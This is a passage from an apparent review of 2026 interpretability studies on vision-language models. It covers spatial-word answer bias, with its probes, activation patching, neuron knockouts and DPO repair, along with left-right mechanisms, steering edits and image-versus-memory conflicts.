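But a perfect two-option score doesn't prove that the model was using the picture, because each case covers only images with one true relation. A model could ignore the image and always rank "behind" above "left" and "left" above "right". On images where the answer is "left", it would score 100% with "left" and "right" as options and 0% once "behind" was available, so it would pass the selection test. Averaged over all pairs of relations, its strict two-option accuracy would be 50%, which is higher than LLaVA-1.5-7B's 37.2% and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B's 47.9%. Of the 55 cases, 27 come from those two models.

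The models do seem able to tell left from right. When Ma and colleagues removed the options and asked for a one-word answer, both models were correct on every left and right image in all three sets. They did much worse on front and behind, and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B answered "right" for all 1,500 images in which the object was in front. Cases that contrast left with right are therefore more convincing than those involving front or behind. A stricter selection rule would also have required the model to choose correctly between the same two words when the other word was the answer.

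### The word or the picture?

Ma and colleagues replaced the added spatial word with "quartz", "violin" or "lantern" and tested every order again. Strict accuracy on the 55 cases fell by an average of 16.7 points, compared with 97.8 points for the spatial word. The scoring is equally demanding in both conditions, so it can't account for the difference. The model chose the added word in 97.7% of its errors when that word was spatial, but in only 1.3% when it was unrelated.

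This shows that adding a third option doesn't lower accuracy in general, but "violin" is easy to dismiss when the question asks where something is. The fourth spatial relation is a fairer comparison. Adding it instead lowered average accuracy from 100% to 50.2%, while the original added word lowered it to 2.2%. In 23 of the cases, the model averaged 97.2% with the fourth relation but failed almost completely with the original word, which was "behind" in 15 of them. So the effect often depends on the particular word added, not just on having another plausible answer.

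The effect also occurs with only two options. When Ma and colleagues removed the wrong alternative, leaving only the true relation and the added word, strict accuracy was 16.3%. A model that answers "left or right?" perfectly may therefore fail on "left or behind?" for the same pictures. The model could be biased towards the word "behind", or it could be unable to distinguish the two positions.

Linear probes provide evidence that the models encode the positions even when they answer wrongly. For each of the seven models, Ma and colleagues trained a four-way probe on last-token states from 800 correct runs, with equal numbers of each relation. They then tested it on runs where the model had chosen the added word, using different scenes. The probes identified the true relation with an average accuracy of 0.998. When they replaced every image with a blank one and repeated the procedure, accuracy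 fell to 0.137, below the 0.25 expected by chance. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.245 on the same held-out runs.

The below-chance result probably comes from the option words. Without a picture, a probe can learn only which option words tend to go with which answer. It was trained on runs the model got right, where the attractive word may often have been the correct answer, but in the test runs that word was always wrong. Consistent with this, the blank-image probes gave the added word a probability 0.345 higher on average than the true relation.

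The real-image probes show that the relation is available at the last position, but not that the model has connected it to the right word. In these renderings the camera and the distance between the objects never change, so a probe can learn to tell "left" from "behind" by the rough layout of the image. Accuracy was already above 0.92 at the first layer in every model, before the backbone had done much processing, so the vision encoder evidently supplies enough information. The model could still fail at the step that turns a layout into a word, which is as much a part of reading the picture as of choosing among options.

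Ma and colleagues also compared attention maps from the last token, which show how much weight that token gives to each part of the image. The maps for correct two-option runs and failed three-option runs were almost identical, with an average correlation of 0.978. The added word does not shift the model's attention to other parts of the image, although attention maps can't show what information the heads copied from the parts they attended to.

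### Exchanging states between the right and wrong runs

Ma and colleagues then patched the whole last-token state between matched prompts, one layer at a time. They pasted the state from the correct two-option run into the failed three-option run (denoising), and also did the reverse (noising).

Rescue and corruption both had the expected effect, but only in the later layers. Rescue became complete at about 60% of network depth on average, and corruption first reduced the accuracy of the correct runs at about 64%. Ma and colleagues describe this as the point where the last-token state becomes sufficient to switch the answer.

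In both directions, patching the late layers would also succeed if it only copied over the other run's answer, so these successes don't show that the bias arises at 60% of depth. The failures in earlier layers are more informative because they show that the choice has not yet reached the last position and must still depend on information elsewhere in the sequence.

Ma and colleagues identified one source of that information in further experiments on InternVL2-1B, which has 24 backbone layers. The donor prompt now had three options, with an unrelated word in place of the added one. They pasted whole states at the token of the added word, or at the last token, and measured how much of the gap in logit difference each patch closed. Patching at the added word worked up to layer 12, and patching at the last token worked from layer 14.

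To test whether the added word's influence moved to the last token, they combined the patches. They restored the added-word state at layer 12, which closed 81.7% of the gap, and then reset the last-token state at layer 14 to its value in the failed run. The reset removed 63.8% of the improvement, so most of the effect passed through that last-token state.

Patching at the added word gives better evidence about the mechanism than the last-token exchange alone, because that word comes well before the position where the model produces its answer. But in the early layers the patch amounts to replacing "behind" with "violin", and the model had already answered correctly with "violin" in the list. The new information is how far up the network the substitution still works. This evidence comes from one case in one small model, with 30 pairs of prompts.

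### Knocking out channels and neurons

A residual-stream state in InternVL2-1B is a list of 896 numbers, and Ma and colleagues call each position in the list a channel. They also studied the neurons inside each MLP block, 4,864 per layer. For each channel and neuron, they measured how much its value at the added word's token differed between a spatial word and the three unrelated words. They then ranked the channels and neurons in each layer by the size of that difference and set the top ones to zero at that token only.

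In InternVL2-1B, zeroing 100 channels (11.2% of the layer's channels) at layer 5, or 200 neurons (4.1% of the layer's neurons) at layer 12, raised accuracy from zero to above 0.80. The table gives the corresponding results for all seven models. Its last column gives the first layer after the best one where no channel knockout reached a third of the peak accuracy.

| Model | Cases | Peak accuracy, channels | Channels needed for 0.80 | Peak accuracy, neurons | Channel effect collapses at layer |
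|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 16 | 0.92 | 1,500 of 4,096 | 0.32 | 8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B | 9 | 1.00 | 50 of 4,096 | 0.74 | 13 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 11 | 1.00 | 500 of 4,096 | 0.53 | 13 |
| InternVL2-1B | 5 | 1.00 | 100 of 896 | 1.00 | 13 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 9 | 0.95 | 50 of 896 | 0.91 | 14 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 2 | 1.00 | 200 of 1,536 | 0.97 | 18 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3 | 0.70 | not reached | 0.68 | 19 |

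The high peaks are not very surprising, because zeroing every channel at the added word's token in the first layer largely removes the word from the prompt. Ma and colleagues also kept only prompts that the model had answered correctly with all three unrelated words, so removing the spatial word was likely to work. The small sets are more interesting because they differ between models. In LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B, 50 of 4,096 channels were enough for 0.80, but LLaVA-1.5-7B, which supplies the most cases, needed more than a third of its channels, and knocking out neurons barely helped. The bias has a compact source in some of these models but apparently not all.

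Zeroing the top-ranked components consistently works better than zeroing random sets of the same size. Part of that advantage may come from the ranking, which favours channels with large values. Zeroing those removes more of the word's vector than zeroing the same number of random channels.

Second, the scores in the table are probably too high. Ma and colleagues chose the channels and neurons by ranking them on the same prompts they used for the scores, then reported the best result over dozens of layers and at least 17 set sizes.

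Ma and colleagues checked this on a held-out case in InternVL2-1B. They fixed the layers in advance and ranked the components on other cases, which shared no prompts with the test case. They then replaced the selected components' values in the failed run with those from the correct run.

| Components in InternVL2-1B | Gap closed, selected | Gap closed, random set of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| 200 channels at layer 5 | 66.3% | 12.4% |
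| 200 neurons at layer 11 | 19.0% | 1.8% |
| 500 neurons at layer 12 | 41.6% | 6.0% |

The selected components clearly do better than random ones on a case that wasn't used to select them. The percentages aren't directly comparable with the accuracies above, because this test restored values from a correct run and measured the logit difference, while the knockout set values to zero and counted correct answers. Components ranked on the two Qwen2-VL-2B cases also worked on additional, less extreme cases from that model, scoring 0.736 against 0.155 for random sets. So the location probably isn't an artefact of choosing and scoring components on the same prompts, at least in these two models.

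These results do not provide a usable fixed edit. The knockout applies only to the token of the added word, which is always wrong in these experiments. Using it this way requires knowing beforehand which option to disregard, and a user who knew that would not need the model's answer. Applying the knockout whenever "behind" appeared would probably suppress that answer on images where it was correct.

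### Training the backbone on one pair of objects

For the lasting repair, Ma and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Here, both answers are single letters. One is the letter of the true relation, and the other is the letter of a wrong option. For each pair, training compares how strongly the model favours the right letter with how strongly the original model did:

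Δ(model) = log p(right letter) − log p(wrong letter)

loss = −log σ(0.2 × [Δ(trained) − Δ(original)])

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training starts from the original model, so the difference in brackets is initially zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the original favours "behind" over "left", with a Δ of −1. If training raises Δ to +4, the difference is 5 and the loss falls to 0.31. Because the loss depends on the change from the original, every pair contributes to training at the start, including pairs the model already gets right.

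Training keeps the original weights frozen and changes only small LoRA adapters, each of which adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an adapter of the size used here has 65,536 trainable numbers, 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the matrix. Ma and colleagues placed adapters on the attention and MLP matrices of the language backbone, but none on the vision encoder or the connector. They trained three sets of adapters for each of the nine models, each with a different random seed.

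All the training images show a yellow torus and a teal pyramid, objects that appear in none of the test sets. The 81,600 answer pairs come from 400 scenes with four images each. Within every scene and order of options, each relation is the right answer as often as it is the wrong one, so a model that learned only to avoid "behind" would lose as much on some pairs as it gained on others. This balance guards against the problem with Thube's patches, which could have succeeded just by making one answer more common.

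On the 55 selected cases, strict accuracy with three options rose from 2.2% to 91.7%, and all seven models improved by at least 80 points. With four options it rose from 3.8% to 81.6%, and with two it stayed at 99.9%. Instructions in the prompt hardly helped. Ma and colleagues tried three, and accuracy reached 10.7% with the best one, which asked the model to choose the option that matched the spatial relation in the image.

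DPO was not essential. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to produce the right letter, scored within 3.8 points of DPO in six models when it used the same data and adapters. The exception was Qwen3-VL-8B, where it reached 39.0% and DPO reached 84.6%, although that model has only three selected cases. General spatial training does not necessarily remove the error either. On the same three cases, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that other researchers had trained extensively on spatial tasks scored 0.6% with three options, compared with 4.5% for the original model.

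Ma and colleagues interpret the success as evidence that the bias is on the language side, because the vision encoder was frozen and one pair of objects could teach little about vision. They add that the repair does not rule out other mechanisms. The backbone also reads the image tokens, so training it can improve how the model interprets a layout as well as how it weighs the answer words. The training examples covered exactly the four relations in the test, with the same type of question and answer, so they could have taught the model which layout goes with "behind". That would reduce the error even if the original cause was a failure to make that connection.

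### Results on other images and other relations

The selected cases are the worst failures on synthetic images. Ma and colleagues also tested the repaired models on every question in the three synthetic sets and in subsets of three public datasets: WhatsUp-B, SpatialMQA-Direct and VSR, the captioned photographs that Thube's audit also draws from. Average strict accuracy across the six datasets rose from 64.9% to 84.9% with two answer options, from 41.8% to 74.4% with three, and from 27.8% to 62.1% with four.

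These averages cover the seven models with selected cases. The other two were already more accurate and improved less. With them included, the four-option average would rise from about 37% before training to 66% afterwards, a gain of 29 points instead of 34.

The gain varied widely between models. LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B rose from 7.2% to 75.3% with four options, and from 0 to 100% on one synthetic set. Qwen2-VL-7B rose only from 76.4% to 79.5%. It had little of this bias before the repair and already scored near the maximum on much of the synthetic data, so a small gain is to be expected from a repair that targets the bias.

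Three of the six datasets were made with the same software as the training images and use the same fixed distance and the same kind of question. VSR, which has 1,357 captions of ordinary photographs, is a harder test of whether the repair generalizes.

| Model | Selected cases, three options: before | After | VSR, four options: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.6% | 82.6% | 8.9% | 16.6% |
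| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B | 1.2% | 96.6% | 17.9% | 23.9% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 1.3% | 98.1% | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| InternVL2-1B | 4.0% | 93.9% | 8.9% | 15.0% |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 5.1% | 94.2% | 13.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 5.0% | 100.0% | 23.5% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | none selected | | 32.8% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | none selected | | 34.6% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.5% | 84.6% | 38.1% | 42.6% |

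All nine models improved on VSR, but the average rose only from about 21% to 29%, and no model reached 50%. The highest achievable score is probably well below 100%, because a model can choose a defensible option and be marked wrong. An object in a photograph can be both to the left of another and in front of it, and VSR's mixture of viewpoints adds to the ambiguity. Even so, the repair nearly eliminated the selected failures but left most of the models' errors on ordinary photographs uncorrected.

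Results were mixed on SpatialMQA-Direct, which has 782 questions about photographs. The largest gain with four options was 32.6 points, but some models became slightly worse with fewer options. With two options, InternVL2-1B lost 3.0 points, Qwen2-VL-2B lost 1.3 and Qwen2-VL-7B lost 0.7. Qwen2-VL-7B also lost 0.3 points with three options. Losses this small could be noise, but they contrast with the large gains that some of the same models made on synthetic images.

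Ma and colleagues also tested two relations that never appeared in training, "on" and "under", using 206 images. When these were the only options, average accuracy across the seven models rose by 1.0 point. Adding "left" or "right" as a third option increased the gain to 5.0 points, and adding both increased it to 7.0. No model got worse in the four-option test.

They present this as transfer to unseen relations, but the models seem to have become better only at rejecting "left" and "right" when neither fits. The repair mainly helped when the wrong options included words from the training data, and it barely affected the choice between the two new words. That is still useful, and it is what a repair of spatial lexical bias should do, but it doesn't show that the models became better at judging relations in general. Other spatial errors may need other repairs. For example, *Beyond the Vision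 Encoder* (2025) addresses a bias in which answers change with where the content sits in the image.

The training had small side effects. Average scores across the seven models changed by −0.46 points on MME and +0.33 on MMBench, which test broad vision-language ability, by +0.19 on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and by +1.40 on IFEval, which tests instruction following. The largest drop for any model on these tests was 2.39 points, for LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B on MME. The quality of image captions also stayed about the same on average. IFEval and captioning require full sentences, so the training does not seem to have damaged the models' ability to write more than answer letters.

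### Whether the located components mattered

Ma and colleagues placed adapters throughout the backbone, including in layers where the knockout had not worked. They did not compare adapters at the located layers with adapters elsewhere, so their results can't show whether finding those layers helped. Supervised fine-tuning gave similar results, so two different training methods succeeded in most models without any information about the channels or neurons. This makes it more likely that most of the improvement came from the training data.

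Patching may still have helped justify leaving the vision encoder unchanged, but the probes had already given a good reason to do so. They recovered the true relation from the first layer of the backbone onwards, so the encoder must have supplied it. A researcher with only the probe results could have chosen the same training data and adapters.

InternVL2-1B would be a convenient model for the missing comparison. The added word's influence leaves its own token around layer 13, so two sets of adapters with the same number of trainable parameters could be compared, one covering only the layers before that point and the other only the layers after it. If the earlier set repaired the error much better, this would support using the knockout to decide where to train. But the later set could also do better, because later layers might learn to discount the added word after its influence had reached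 the last position.

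## Left-right relations and the tokens that carry them

The probes in the experiments on spatial answer options showed that a model's states can contain the true relation even when its answer is wrong, but not which of those states the model uses. In 2026, several groups used patching to find out, and they mostly agree on the route. Information about the objects' positions starts in the image tokens, moves to the question words that name the objects, and reaches the last token in the late layers. Patching has been less successful at correcting mistakes. Most experiments only redirected answers that were already right, and the fixed edits tried on real photographs brought modest gains at best.

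### Swapping states between a photograph and its mirror image

In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026), Kang, Chen and colleagues ran models on a photograph and its mirror image with the same question, then copied states from the mirrored run into the original run. The photographs came from COCO-spatial, a set of everyday scenes with labelled spatial relations.

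One of Kang and colleagues' example questions is "Is the thermometer to the left or right of the desktop?", followed by an instruction to answer left or right. Suppose the thermometer is on the left in the original photograph and so on the right in the mirror image. LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 image tokens and then 22 text tokens. The word "thermometer" is split into two text tokens, "therm" and "ometer", and they patch the second, by which point the model has read the whole word. The table shows how far each swap moves the answer from "left" towards "right", following the pattern they found.

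| States copied from the mirrored run | Positions overwritten | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All image tokens | 576 | strong effect | fading | almost none |
| "ometer" and "desktop" | 2 | almost none | clear effect | almost none |
| All text tokens | 22 | almost none | growing | strong effect |

Swapping every image token in an early layer amounts to showing the model the other photograph. Swapping every text token in a late layer also swaps the last one, where the model produces its answer, so that patch may only copy the answer over. Swapping only the two object words is more informative, because it shifts the answer by changing 2 of almost 600 positions, neither of which is the last.

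As a control, Kang and colleagues swapped states between photographs that differed in colour instead of layout. The measured shifts ranged from about −20 to 20 times the original gap between the two runs. A change of colour should barely affect a left-right answer, so the gap is close to zero, and dividing by it produces large positive or negative values. The control is therefore hard to interpret and doesn't establish that the colour swap left the answer unchanged.

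### Spatial IDs

Kang and colleagues propose that the state at an object's name is roughly the sum of the object's meaning and its location. They call the location part a spatial ID. To extract it, they placed renderings of 55 objects on random backgrounds, so that the objects appeared in every cell of a 4 by 4 grid, and recorded the state h at the object's name. The average of h over all 16 cells keeps the meaning but favours no location, so subtracting it leaves the location:

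ID(cell) = average over objects of [h(object in that cell) − mean of h(object) over all 16 cells]

To "move" an object to the right, they added the ID of a right-hand cell to the state at the object's name and subtracted the ID of the mirrored cell on the left. They scaled each ID to five times the length of the original state, a large change. On COCO-spatial, this reversed the model's preference between the true relation and its opposite in a median of about 64% of cases across 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Random vectors of the same length reversed it in 29.5%.

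The comparison slightly favours the IDs, because Kang and colleagues report results for the three layers where ID steering worked best and use the same layers for noise. But the gap between IDs and noise is wide. IDs also reversed more preferences when added to the object words than when added to the words "left" and "right". The figures were 81% and 48% in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and 46% and 26% in LLaVA-7B.

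This is good evidence that the models use spatial IDs, but it isn't a repair. The aim was to reverse the model's original answer, right or wrong, so the intervention presumably changed many more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. In one example photograph, steering corrected a wrong answer about a bottle and a plant, but the experimenter had to know which direction to steer.

Steering is also less trustworthy for relations other than left and right. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) reports a test of 14 VLMs, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, in which the image was replaced with a blank grey one. Left-right answers depended on the image. Vertical answers were mostly a default that didn't depend on it, although probing and steering results had suggested that the models read height from the image. Depth answers depended on the image, but with the sign reversed, and scored below chance.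 Kang and colleagues found a related confusion in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where IDs that differed only in height also changed answers about front and behind.

### Faulty IDs and wrong answers

Kang and colleagues next tested whether wrong IDs accompany wrong answers. They chose LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which made the most mistakes on COCO-spatial. They read each object's horizontal position from the states at the two object names and compared the distance between the two positions with the true distance. In both models, the positions deviated further towards the wrong side when the answer was wrong. The later layers thus seem to reason correctly from positions that are already faulty.

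To find where the positions go wrong, they blurred either the object or one of four other places in the photograph. When LLaVA's answer was wrong, blurring another place tended to affect it more than blurring the object did. They take this to mean that LLaVA's vision encoder had failed to pick out the object. Llama-3.2-Vision showed no such difference, so they suspect that its errors arise when image information is transferred to the words. They call these conclusions preliminary. The evidence consists of shifts between overlapping distributions, which aren't enough to identify the cause of any particular mistake.

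They also tried supplying the correct IDs, on synthetic images like those used for extraction. Inserting the IDs at layer 1 raised LLaVA's accuracy 13.4% above its baseline. Llama-3.2-Vision, which was more accurate to begin with, gained about 1% at best. This corrects errors that the models make on their own, but it is an oracle patch, because supplying both objects' true locations requires already knowing the answer. Oddly, inserting IDs in LLaVA's middle layers had little effect, even though the mirror-image swaps suggest that the object words matter most there.

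Kang and colleagues made one lasting repair by training part of the vision encoder in a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on synthetic images, with a penalty when the IDs at layer 11 differed from the correct ones. After 3,200 training steps, accuracy on COCO-spatial's real photographs had risen from 77% to 91%. The same training without the penalty reached 85%, so ordinary training accounted for 8 points of the gain and the penalty for at most 6. Kang and colleagues write that both versions peak at around 90%, so the penalty may mainly have sped up learning.

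### Two sources of position

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, traced where the object words get their location information in five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They used images of three items in a row, such as coloured squares, and asked questions such as which colour was to the left of the green square. For each setting they patched 100 pairs of images (50 for Pixtral-12B), all of which the model had answered correctly.

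Their first experiment tests whether a patch transfers a location or a finished answer. Suppose the correct choice in the recipient image is the leftmost square, which is red, and the rightmost is blue. In the donor image, the correct choice is the rightmost square, which is black. A patch at the last token will produce "black" if it transfers the donor's answer and "blue" if it transfers only which square to choose. In Qwen2-VL-7B, patches up to layer 19 changed nothing, patches at layers 20 to 22 produced "blue", and later ones produced "black". For about three layers, then, the last token holds a position that the model has not yet turned into a colour, so a patch there transfers the position rather than the donor's answer.

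Cui and colleagues then looked for the source of that position in the image tokens. Swapping the tokens of the left and right squares did not reliably change the answer. When they also swapped the strips of background above and below the squares, the answer flipped, and in Qwen2-VL-7B this worked from the input to the language backbone up to layer 24. The vision encoder evidently spreads an object's position across a whole column of the image, so an experimenter who patches only the object's tokens may wrongly conclude that the image tokens don't matter.

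The second mechanism is in the language backbone. Cui and colleagues revealed it by removing the vision encoder's position information. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square alone in the middle of an image, and replaced the background tokens with those from an empty image. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 60% on squares and to 43% on pictures of everyday objects, where guessing would give 33%. Exchanging just the squares' tokens now flipped the answer, but only in the backbone's middle layers, about 11 to 20. The backbone can therefore determine left-right order without the encoder's position information, presumably from the order of the tokens in the sequence, but less accurately.

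Models differ in how much they rely on each mechanism. In Pixtral-12B, exchanging strips worked only in layers 8 to 17, which suggests that the model relies mainly on the backbone. Pixtral was also the weakest of the five models at the task, scoring 55% on the squares.

In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support for the vision encoder's role. They left every pixel in place but gave each square of the image the position code of its mirrored column. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3-2B, this reproduced the model's answer to the flipped image on 84 to 93% of left-right questions from CV-Bench, a benchmark of real images. Reversing the position codes in the language backbone changed at most 2.8% of answers. The high figures partly reflect disruption, because the questions have two options and any disturbance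 that changes the answer produces the other one. Even so, random shuffles of the position codes flipped answers 19 to 31 percentage points more often when they reversed the two objects' order than when they preserved it.

### Strengthening the position signal

If the vision encoder's signal is the main one, strengthening it might correct natural errors. Cui, Prakash and colleagues trained linear probes to tell left from right and above from below, using image tokens from questions that the model answered correctly. They then added the probes' directions, multiplied by a strength between 1 and 15, to every image token. This fixed edit doesn't require knowing where the objects are.

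The test used 440 COCO-spatial items, and an item counted as correct only if the model chose the right answer with the options in both orders. Accuracy depends heavily on the scoring method.

| Condition | Qwen2-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60.0% | 52.7% |
| Best strength for each item, right answers assumed unchanged | 82% | 72% |
| One strength for all items, right answers assumed unchanged | 77% | 65% |
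| Strength 6, every item tested again | 70.9% | 53.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning prompt, every item tested again | 75.2% | 46.4% |

In the highest results, the edit corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's failures and 40.2% of Gemma's. Those results depend on choosing the best strength for each item, which requires knowing its right answer, and Cui and colleagues present them as an upper bound. The tests also covered only failures, so they don't show how often the edit broke right answers. When Cui and colleagues retested every item, the edit corrected 36.9% of Qwen2-VL-2B's failures and broke 6.4% of its right answers, for a net gain of 11 points. In Gemma, it corrected 22.6% and broke 18.5%, and accuracy rose by less than a point. Asking Qwen2-VL-2B to reason step by step gave a larger net gain than the edit, although it broke more right answers.

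Part of the effect seems specific to the probe directions. When the edit strength was chosen on some failures and tested on others, the edit corrected 32% of Qwen2-VL-2B's left-right failures and 38% of its above-below failures, while random directions corrected 16% and 19%. The evidence is much weaker for Gemma's left-right failures, where the edit corrected 9 of 41 and a random direction corrected 7.

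It is less clear that the edit strengthens the position signal. As described, it adds the same vector to every image token, which leaves the differences between tokens on the left and right unchanged. The shift could still affect how later layers process position, but it could also just change the model's general preference for one answer, and a test on failures alone can't distinguish the two. On What'sUp, a set of photographs of household objects in controlled positions, the edit corrected about half of Gemma's 55 failures on questions about "on" and "under". The right answer was "on" in 53 of those 55, so a push towards that word would have worked as well.

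At strength 6, the edit lowered accuracy by up to 5 points on seven benchmarks that don't test spatial relations. The larger Qwen models also made few errors for it to correct. Qwen2-VL-7B had 11 failures on COCO-spatial, and the edit corrected 3 of them.

### Swapped places and reversed roles

To answer "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?", a model must locate both animals and identify which one the question is about. A model that confuses the animals' locations can give the same wrong answer as one that confuses their roles. Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, separated these errors with paired tests. One test swaps the objects' places in the image and keeps the question, while the other keeps the image and asks where the cat is relative to the dog. The correct answer reverses in both tests.

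A model can have high ordinary accuracy and still fail some of these tests. On What'sUp, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B answered 88.9% of the original questions correctly, but it got both versions right for only 81.0% of the role reversals and 78.3% of the location swaps.

Song and colleagues then patched three models, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B, on synthetic scenes with three objects. After a location swap, restoring all the image tokens in early layers brought back the original answer almost every time. In the middle layers the effective patch was at the object names, and in the late layers it was at the last token, which agrees with the results of Kang and colleagues' mirror-image swaps. After a role reversal, restoring the image tokens did nothing, because the image comes before the question and its tokens are therefore identical in both runs. Only patches at the object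 names and, in later layers, at the last token worked.

In the earliest layers, patching the object names after a role reversal just rewrites the question, so success there reveals little. Still, changing the image tokens may correct a mistake about location, but it is the wrong fix if the model has confused the roles. Song and colleagues patched only pairs in which the model had answered both versions correctly, so they didn't show how many natural errors are of either kind. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, most of the remaining errors were answers that stated the same relation whichever object the question asked about. Confused roles would produce that pattern, but so would a failure to locate one of the objects.

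Song and colleagues also steered each kind of information separately. Exchanging the location IDs at the two object names flipped up to 75.0% of answers in LLaVA, 93.8% in InternVL3.5 and 87.5% in Pixtral, again on synthetic scenes. For the roles, they averaged the difference between an object's state when the question asks about it and its state when it is the point of reference:

role direction = average of [h(object asked about) − h(same object as reference)]

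Adding this direction at the name of the object asked about, and subtracting it at the other name, should make the objects' roles clearer. This edit requires only the question, whereas inserting the correct spatial IDs requires knowing the objects' true locations. Song and colleagues chose the layers and strengths using synthetic scenes, then tested the edit on every question about left, right, on and under in one part of What'sUp, including questions the models already answered correctly.

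| Model | Accuracy: before | After | Both roles right: before | After | Both layouts right: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 82.2% | 84.0% | 70.6% | 73.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 97.3% | 97.4% | 96.1% | 96.6% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Pixtral-12B | 83.5% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 72.3% | 67.3% | 70.5% |

The gains are small, but they were measured on real photographs with settings fixed in advance, and they are net of any right answers the edit made wrong. With the same settings, the models also became more consistent under role reversal on COCO-spatial, though most inconsistencies remained. Confused roles may cause only some of these inconsistencies, or a single direction may be too crude to correct the confusion.

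### When position information reaches the answer

A model can judge which side an object is on even when it can't outline the object accurately. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 614 What'sUp photographs by replacing an object's image tokens with an average image embedding. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy at drawing a box around the object fell from 84.5% to 19.6%, but accuracy on four-way questions about its relation to another object fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. Replacing the same number of random tokens instead left relation accuracy at 95.4%. Replacing the object's tokens and a one-token margin around them lowered it to 89.7%.

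The strips that Cui, Prakash and colleagues found suggest a likely explanation, which is that the vision encoder has already copied the object's rough position into the background tokens before they reach the language backbone. Liu and colleagues report a similar separation in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but the model scored 24.8% on the four-way questions before they removed anything. That is no better than guessing, so the result is weak evidence. Their experiment removed information from the models and did not attempt to correct errors.

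They also found that an object's position becomes readable in the backbone's layers before the relation does. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, tested when such information starts to affect the answer. They showed photographs to ten VLMs with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using 120 to 200 photographs for most models, and asked which quarter of each contained a named object. They then changed the activations at the object's name by adding a vector that pointed from one quarter to another, and measured how much more often the answer moved to the new quarter than with a random vector of equal length.

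In the first eight or so layers, the direction had almost no effect in any model. The effect peaked at layer 16 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B (16 percentage points) and at layer 12 in Janus-Pro-7B (33 points). In some models, it moved to the last token in later layers. In InternVL3-8B, on a second set of photographs, the effect peaked at layer 12 for the object's name (11 points) and at layer 20 for the last token (46 points). An edit at the right token can therefore fail because it is made in the wrong layer.

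The effect also depended on the prompt's wording. When Wang and Xu added "Let's think step by step", the effect at the object's name fell below 1 point in eight of the ten models. However, they measured it immediately after the prompt, when a model would normally start reasoning rather than choose an option. In three models, they let the reasoning run and patched just before the final letter, and the direction again raised the score of the intended option. Timing probably explains some of the drop but not all of it, because a prompt that asked the model to describe where it saw the object also delayed the answer, yet the effect remained positive in all ten models.

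Wang and Xu measured redirected answers, so a large effect doesn't mean the intervention corrected anything. In Janus-Pro-7B, the descriptive prompt raised the effect at the object's name to 40 points, more than in any other model. But when they let the steered model write full answers, its accuracy, which was between 50% and 58%, did not change.

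## Conflicts between what the image shows and what the model remembers

A model can answer a left-right question only from the image. For other questions, it also has an answer from its training data, which can conflict with what the image shows. A VLM shown a picture of a blue strawberry may answer "red" when asked what colour it is. It may also make the opposite error, answering "blue" when asked what colour strawberries usually are. Here "blue" is the image answer and "red" is the memory answer, and the question determines which is right.

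For colours, the second error is much more common. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters on 467 pictures of recoloured objects. When asked for the object's colour in the picture, every model gave the image answer at least 86% of the time. When asked for the object's usual colour, the models gave the memory answer for only 18 to 56% of the recoloured pictures, compared with 92 to 96% of ordinary ones.

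In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that six models relied more on the image for colour and size, but more on memory for counts, weights and the setting of a scene. An edit that pushes every answer towards the image could therefore correct errors caused by relying too much on memory, but worsen those caused by relying too much on the image.

### Does the model register the blue?

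A model that calls a blue strawberry red may have failed to register the colour, or it may have registered the colour but answered from memory. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (April 2026) argues for the second explanation, using 493 recoloured images and ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

The researchers first measured how far each model's internal states on a recoloured image were from its states on the original. If the model had not encoded the new colour, this distance should have been smaller when it answered with the remembered colour. It was not consistently smaller, since the average distance for correct answers ranged from 0.81 to 1.20 times the average for wrong ones across models. The distance also predicted individual answers barely better than chance. Linear probes separated the colour information well from the first tenth of the network onwards, and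 their confidence was about the same for the model's right and wrong answers.

These results show that recolouring an image changes the model's internal representations, but not necessarily that those representations encode "blue". The distance reflects any difference between the two images, and a probe that only detected unnatural colouring might have done as well here. The paper acknowledges that probes trained on specific attribute labels would better test whether a model encodes the attribute itself.

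The researchers also found that the gap between the two answers' logits at the final layer predicted which models did well, but the distance did not. The first finding is close to restating the result, because the model gives the answer with the higher logit.

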